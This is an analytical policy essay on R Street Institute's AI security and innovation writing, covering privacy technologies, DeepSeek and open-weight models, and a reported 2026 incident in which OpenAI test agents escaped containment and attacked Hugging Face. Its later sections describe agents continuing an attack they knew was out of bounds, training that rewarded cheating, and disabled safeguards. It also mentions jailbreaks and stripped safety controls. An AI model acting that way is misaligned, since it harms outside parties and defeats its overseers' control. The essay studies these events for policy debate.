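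**Federated learning** trains a shared model without moving the data. In Ward's example, several basketball teams want to predict injuries without showing each other their players' medical records. Each team trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them into a better model and sends it back. Ward doesn't mention any drawbacks, but the changes can leak information about the players, and a dishonest team could send false ones to corrupt the model for everybody.

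**Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted patient records to a cloud company, which would run calculations on them and return a result that only the hospital could decrypt. The method needs far more computing power than ordinary processing, which Ward says puts it out of reach for many organisations. As a sign of slow adoption, he cites a forecast that the whole market will be worth only $358 million by 2028.

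Ward wants federal grants for these technologies, and Pugh and Wong suggested legal protection for companies that adopt them "in good faith". That protection would need a technical standard, because a company using ε = 5 could truthfully say it had adopted differential privacy while giving Anna almost no privacy. None of the three technologies would protect a hospital's original records from a thief who breaks into the hospital's system and can read them, so they can't replace limits on data collection.

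### DeepSeek and isolated deployment

The team's writing on open-weight models grew out of a similar worry about data reaching China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and some people in the American debate called for banning it or even making it a crime to download. Two weeks later, Wong called a ban "shortsighted" in *DeepSeek's Cybersecurity Failures Expose a Bigger Risk*.

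Wong acknowledged R1's flaws. Researchers had found an unprotected DeepSeek database that exposed users' chat histories and access keys. Others had jailbroken the model and obtained malicious code and instructions for incendiary devices. But people around the world had already downloaded R1, so an American ban would do little to limit its use elsewhere and would stop Americans from studying it.

Wong proposed isolating R1 instead. Microsoft had quickly placed the model in a monitored environment on its cloud service, where customers could use it without exposing sensitive data. Smaller developers could run it on air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks, and control who had access.

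A hospital that runs R1 on its own disconnected server sends DeepSeek nothing, so a leak at DeepSeek would not expose the hospital's chats. But Just Security warns that a developer could embed harmful behaviour in the model itself. An isolated coding assistant could still suggest insecure code that an employee copies into a live system. Isolation also doesn't protect against criminals who download the model, because they decide how to run it.

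### Testing, liability and foreign models

In the 2025 Action Plan comments, Pugh and Wong proposed a voluntary checklist of guidelines for open-weight models, which they preferred to licences or compulsory certification. Developers would test their models thoroughly before release, document the models' origins and add safeguards for uses such as critical infrastructure. Wong's R Street roadmap of 31 July 2025, *Open-Source AI in America*, added proposals for partnerships between government and industry to validate models, and for technical tools to track their origins.

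Both papers also proposed liability protection that varies with risk. The developer of a low-risk model, such as an educational tool, would have broad protection from lawsuits if someone else misused it. This approach makes sense for a narrow tool but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same weights can help one person learn chemistry and another write malware. The roadmap doesn't explain who would decide how risky such a model is.

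In the cybersecurity section of the 2025 comments, Pugh and Wong also favour "exploring necessary restrictions on foreign AI models like DeepSeek", which seems to conflict with the previous proposal. But a few pages later they recommend secure deployment over blanket bans and praise Microsoft for hosting DeepSeek's R1.

The two positions are compatible if the restrictions apply to particular uses. The government could ban DeepSeek's online service from official devices, or its models from power stations, and still let researchers run the weights on isolated machines. A general ban on downloading the weights would contradict Wong's argument that such bans achieve little. Pugh and Wong don't say which restrictions they mean, so the comments could support either a modest procurement rule or something much broader.

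### Dalton's case for open models

Mark Dalton wrote about open models for the R Street Institute's innovation team in *Model Panic* (July 2026). Wong's roadmap had described China's open models as a calculated attempt to spread its technology and values. Dalton gave more weight to the harm America does itself by treating openness as Chinese or dangerous. He noted that Linux, whose code anyone can inspect and improve, runs on more than 96% of the top million web servers.

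Dalton's main argument, like Tarnowski's, is that restricting a model doesn't contain its capabilities. He also cites Aisle's work with open-weight models, but his better example is GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released on 13 June, the day after the American models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline. Dalton says GLM 5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unavailable for 18 days, which gave developers abroad a good reason to switch.

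The comparison with Linux has limits. Programmers can find flaws in Linux by reading its code, but nobody can read billions of model parameters in the same way. Linux's maintainers can also issue a fix for a bad version, whereas a model's developer can't make people stop using a dangerous model they have already downloaded.

Lawfare makes the security case more directly. It accepts that running DeepSeek's models locally can reduce the espionage risk, but sees the "real danger" in malicious actors using the models. A Just Security article that favours open models summarises the sceptics' view that such misuse is hard to prevent because users can remove a model's safety features and its developer can't monitor what they do with it. Dalton himself reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed stripping the safety controls from GLM 5.2. He proposes investment in validation, voluntary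 guidelines and more research, but these measures would not stop the hackers.

Dalton's argument is strong when an equally capable model is already free to download, because a restriction then mostly burdens people who obey it. His argument is weaker for a model that is clearly more capable than any free alternative. Keeping that model's weights private for even a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws, as Ee and Kraprayoon argued about Mythos, and defenders can't regain that time once the weights are published.

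US officials were soon considering the kind of foreign restrictions that Pugh and Wong had left undefined. On 22 July the White House science adviser accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation. Within hours the Treasury secretary warned of possible sanctions, according to ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive promoted an open letter in which 35 companies, including Microsoft, urged the government not to over-restrict open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Sanctions might deter a company from copying American models, but they couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

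## How the security work differs from the institute's innovation policy

R Street's security and innovation writers reach many of the same conclusions about AI, but the cyber team worried mostly about attackers, while Adam Thierer worries mostly about regulators. Their views are easy to compare because the institute submitted two responses on the same day to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan.

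### Two filings on one day

On 15 March 2025 Thierer submitted the R Street Institute's general comments. Pugh and Wong submitted the cyber team's comments on security and privacy.

| | Pugh and Wong | Thierer |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | State-backed hackers, insecure foreign models, stolen personal data | Fear-driven rules, conflicting state laws, the risk of copying Europe |
| Work for federal agencies | NIST sets out acceptable risk, CISA writes guidance for each industry, the Defense Department expands AI-based offensive operations | Remove obstacles to AI, enforce existing law as needed, keep NIST's work voluntary |
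| Binding rules they accept | A privacy law with data-security duties, and possibly restrictions on foreign models | Existing consumer, civil rights and product law, a privacy law without AI clauses, some export controls on hardware |
| Main evidence | Reports of actual attacks and leaks, and the working group's articles | The growth of the American internet economy and Europe's weaker record |

Some of these differences are only a division of labour. Pugh and Wong wrote that their comments dealt "strictly" with privacy and cybersecurity, and they referred readers to Thierer for other issues. Thierer called their comments "supplemental" and cited their January 2025 priorities paper when arguing that NIST's approach should stay voluntary.

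Pugh, Wong and Thierer also agree on a good deal. All three want the United States to stay ahead of China, praise the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in January 2025, and quote Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris against restricting the technology. Pugh and Wong reject licensing for open models, and Thierer rejects any "top-down, ex-ante regulatory regime", meaning rules that apply before anything has gone wrong.

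Thierer draws a different lesson from DeepSeek than Pugh and Wong do. Thierer saw the R1 model as a "wakeup call" about competition. Chinese developers had made major advances despite American export controls, so he wanted the administration to cut back Biden's latest expansion of those controls and support American open models. Pugh and Wong saw R1 mainly as a security failure. They wanted to explore restrictions on models like it and to keep critical AI components away from adversaries. The two positions can be reconciled, since Thierer accepts some hardware controls, but the filings offer officials rather different advice about how much to restrict.

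They also differ on when to act. Thierer wants agencies to regulate what an AI system does rather than what goes into it, and to enforce existing laws when a problem appears. Much security work consists of checking those inputs. Suppose hackers poison the training data of a hospital's scan-reading model. Thierer's main remedies would be product recalls and lawsuits, which come after the model has missed someone's tumour. Under Pugh and Wong's approach, the hospital would have industry guidance on checking the data beforehand. That guidance would be voluntary, which gives Thierer no reason to object to it, so the difference rarely turns into a dispute about law.

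The security work and the institute's innovation policy could have conflicted over Thierer's "learning period moratorium", a temporary limit on new AI regulation. The version in his March filing covered federal, state and local rules. Taken literally, it would have stopped federal agencies from writing the restrictions on foreign models that Pugh and Wong wanted to explore. Thierer conceded that deciding the scope of a moratorium would be "challenging".

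He also uses a different kind of evidence. He argues that light regulation in the 1990s let the American internet industry flourish, and he cites government figures showing that the digital economy supported 8.9 million jobs and made up 10% of GDP in 2022. The figures show that the industry is large, but not that light regulation made it so, since America also had deep capital markets and a huge single-language market, which Europe lacked. Economic growth is also weak evidence about security, because an industry can grow quickly while selling insecure software. Pugh and Wong give few examples of attacks, but those examples bear more directly on what they were asking for.

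Thierer's reliance on existing law has a further problem. He counts lawsuits among the remedies that make new AI rules unnecessary, but he would also like to extend Section 230 to AI systems. That law shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, so extending it would remove some of the lawsuits he relies on.

### Thierer's case against early regulation

On 21 May 2025 Thierer told a House subcommittee that American AI companies risked being squeezed by both European and American rules. The "Brussels Effect" is the tendency of European rules to spread abroad because global companies often find it simplest to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Thierer used "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital, to mean excessive rules from American states and cities. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. He asked the subcommittee to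 imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room dealing with hundreds of different definitions and requirements.

That is a reasonable worry for a small company, although most bills never become law, so a count of bills exaggerates the burden.

By then he was asking for a moratorium on state and local rules only. He cited as precedents a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from overregulating commercial human spaceflight. Both were much narrower than a moratorium on AI rules. The 1998 law dealt with taxes. The 2004 law covered a tiny industry whose passengers knew they were taking a risk, whereas AI is used in hospitals, banks and hiring, often on people who never chose it.

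In reply to the charge that a moratorium would leave consumers unprotected, Thierer listed laws that already apply, including those on unfair business practices, civil rights and defective products. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection and data-security laws cover AI. States could also keep passing rules that apply to all technologies, provided these did not interfere with interstate AI commerce. A House committee had already put a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

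The difference in priorities is clearest in two replies to a House working group on privacy, which had asked how to protect people's data. Pugh replied on 27 March 2025 with an outline of a federal privacy law. A week later, Thierer (2025) used his reply, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, to argue against "premature" AI regulation. Thierer also supports a privacy law, and Congress could pass one while holding off on AI regulation.

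In *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony*, given in June, Thierer (2025) did list security among five priorities for the government's own use of AI, and like the cyber team he wanted to replace old federal computer systems. But much of his argument concerned the cost of state rules. He cited an estimate by CCIA, a technology trade association, that overriding state AI rules could benefit the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. The estimate assumes that AI will raise productivity and therefore tax revenue, and CCIA's members would gain from the change.

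### What the cyber team meant by "AI safety"

The cyber team's language moved closer to Thierer's between 2024 and 2025. In its 2024 governance article, which grew out of the working group, R Street called for government and private support for research in "AI safety and security". It singled out the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST had formed from companies, universities and other groups to help write guidelines on testing AI. The consortium's work included red-teaming, evaluating models' capabilities, and watermarking AI-generated content. R Street wanted such efforts "encouraged and appropriately funded".

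In March 2025, Pugh and Wong wrote that concerns about "safety", a term they put in quotation marks, had often served to justify overly cautious policies. They quoted Vance's remark that "hand wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and presented AI security as the useful alternative. They also urged the government to promote American security principles abroad, partly to counter foreign governments that wanted restrictive "AI safety" measures.

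Pugh and Wong never explained the shift, but there are several possible reasons for it. The administration had changed, and a filing addressed to the Trump administration was likely to use its vocabulary. The 2024 article drew on the working group's varied views, while Pugh and Wong were writing for their own team in 2025. They may also have come to use "safety" as a name for a kind of regulation they disliked, without changing their minds about testing, or they may have changed their minds.

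Their recommendations changed less than their vocabulary. In 2025 they still wanted red-teaming toolkits, rigorous testing of open models and NIST guidance on risk, although they no longer recommended the consortium. But if "safety" mostly means needless restriction in this narrower language, it becomes harder to say who should deal with an AI system that causes harm without an attacker. Pugh and Wong told the government to concentrate on "evidence-based threats", and their examples were attacks on models and data breaches.

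By October 2025, R Street had put both portfolios under Mark Dalton, and the two lines of argument appeared together in a filing to the White House on regulatory reform. R Street called AI security a "prerequisite" for lasting progress, not a constraint on innovation, but it also treated some security rules as obstacles. Its main example was FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, which takes six to 18 months. R Street argued that this can't work for AI models that are retrained weekly, daily or even constantly. Most large language models don't fit that description, since their developers usually release fixed versions, but a new version every few months would still outpace an 18-month review.

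The filing kept much of the cyber team's programme. R Street asked CISA for a voluntary system for disclosing flaws in AI models and asked NIST for voluntary guidance on building them securely. It also wanted legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. It made one firmer request, that the government require companies selling it AI to demonstrate suitable security practices. Such a purchasing rule binds anyone who wants the contract, but Thierer's objections to regulating the whole market don't apply to it.

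### Dalton on the agent incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 tested this combined approach. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Other developers also reported escapes. Dalton responded on 22 October in the R Street Institute's *Containment Failure* (2026).

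He thinks talk of "rogue agents" treats software too much like a person and has caused a panic, with politicians calling for more regulation and even a slowdown in AI development. He sees the incidents as failures of operational security, the everyday work of controlling access, watching for trouble and responding to it. Engineers have known for decades how to keep untrusted software in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. He concludes that AI companies need better-designed systems and more security professionals on their test teams, not more government oversight bodies.

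Dalton has good evidence about the test itself. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products use. By the company's own analysis, the software and standing instructions around the model in ChatGPT would have made a breakout more than 100 times less likely. Its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Staff also treated warning signs, such as service outages, as minor faults, when standard practice is to suspend the test and find the cause.

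Many security professionals see it the same way. The head of Horizon3.ai, which builds AI agents for defenders, said his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Experts told Axios they were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to notice such behaviour as it happened. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes a SentinelOne executive who complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for predictions of doom. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, told Johnson that companies could monitor agents and limit their permissions, though this would reduce capability and speed.

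Not all the professionals Johnson interviewed share Dalton's view of government. Some criticised the absence of federal oversight and of truly independent review. Someone can believe both that a company made basic security mistakes and that an outsider should check whether it has fixed them.

### Containment and misalignment

Dalton objects that two AI safety organisations, and no cybersecurity firms, carried out the independent investigation. He has a point about its scope, since *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered the agents' conduct and excluded OpenAI's planned repairs. But OpenAI's own inquiry had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike.

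The investigators' main finding was that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This is hard to explain in purely operational terms, because a fault in the sandbox explains how the agents could get out, but not why they kept going anyway.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives causes of both kinds. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in the test. The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI now plans to spend more on both security and alignment, which means getting models to act as their developers intend.

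Even Dalton's best figure, a hundredfold reduction, supports both accounts. The reduction comes partly from the instructions given to the model, which change what it tries to do but don't strengthen the sandbox. It also leaves some risk when a company runs many agents at once. If 1,000 agents would otherwise have broken out, up to ten still might.

The containment failure and the model's misalignment both help explain the attack on Hugging Face. A secure sandbox at OpenAI would probably have kept these agents in, and even without one, they would not have attacked if they had stopped when they recognised they were out of bounds.

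The distinction matters more once a model leaves the laboratory. A company can cut a test off from the internet, but an agent that pays suppliers has to be able to send money. If training has taught it to get a task marked complete by any available means, it might misuse a payment it is authorised to make. The narrow permissions that Wong and Saade recommended for agents limit how much money it can lose, but they don't ensure that it pays the right supplier. Dalton is right that companies can improve containment soonest, but that doesn't mean alignment can wait. He prefers engineering to oversight, which leaves open how outsiders would know that either problem had been solved.

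### Who should answer for a breakout

Several writers had already examined the same events and asked the government to do more. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in the AI companies' security practices, as Dalton does, but also in the regulatory structures. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation.

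The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* describes how, in 1988, a student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disrupted much of the early internet. A commission observed that he had worked in a computing culture without clear security norms or reporting policies. The Defense Department then funded CERT, a team that coordinated responses to such incidents but had no regulatory power. CERT is the kind of public body the cyber team usually favoured, and it suggests there is a middle option between Dalton's test teams and a new regulator.

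Another option is to hold the companies liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* why the main federal hacking law fits badly. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Morris's case was easier because he had meant to get into the computers. The appeals court found that intent sufficient, although he said he had meant no damage.

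The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that this defence weakens with each new incident, because companies now know what their agents can do. Others suggested civil lawsuits or action by the Federal Trade Commission against unfair business practices, though Johnson found complications with nearly every option. These are among the remedies Thierer says make new AI laws unnecessary. If no existing law can hold a company responsible when its agents break into another company's systems, his case for a moratorium looks much weaker.

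Dalton's account also helps people who want to sue. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* compares several ways of describing the incident, including as an industrial accident in which a company developing a new chemical has a "containment failure" and pollutes its surroundings. Talos calls this the liability narrative. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, and the company could hardly argue that the danger was new if those precautions had been well understood for decades.
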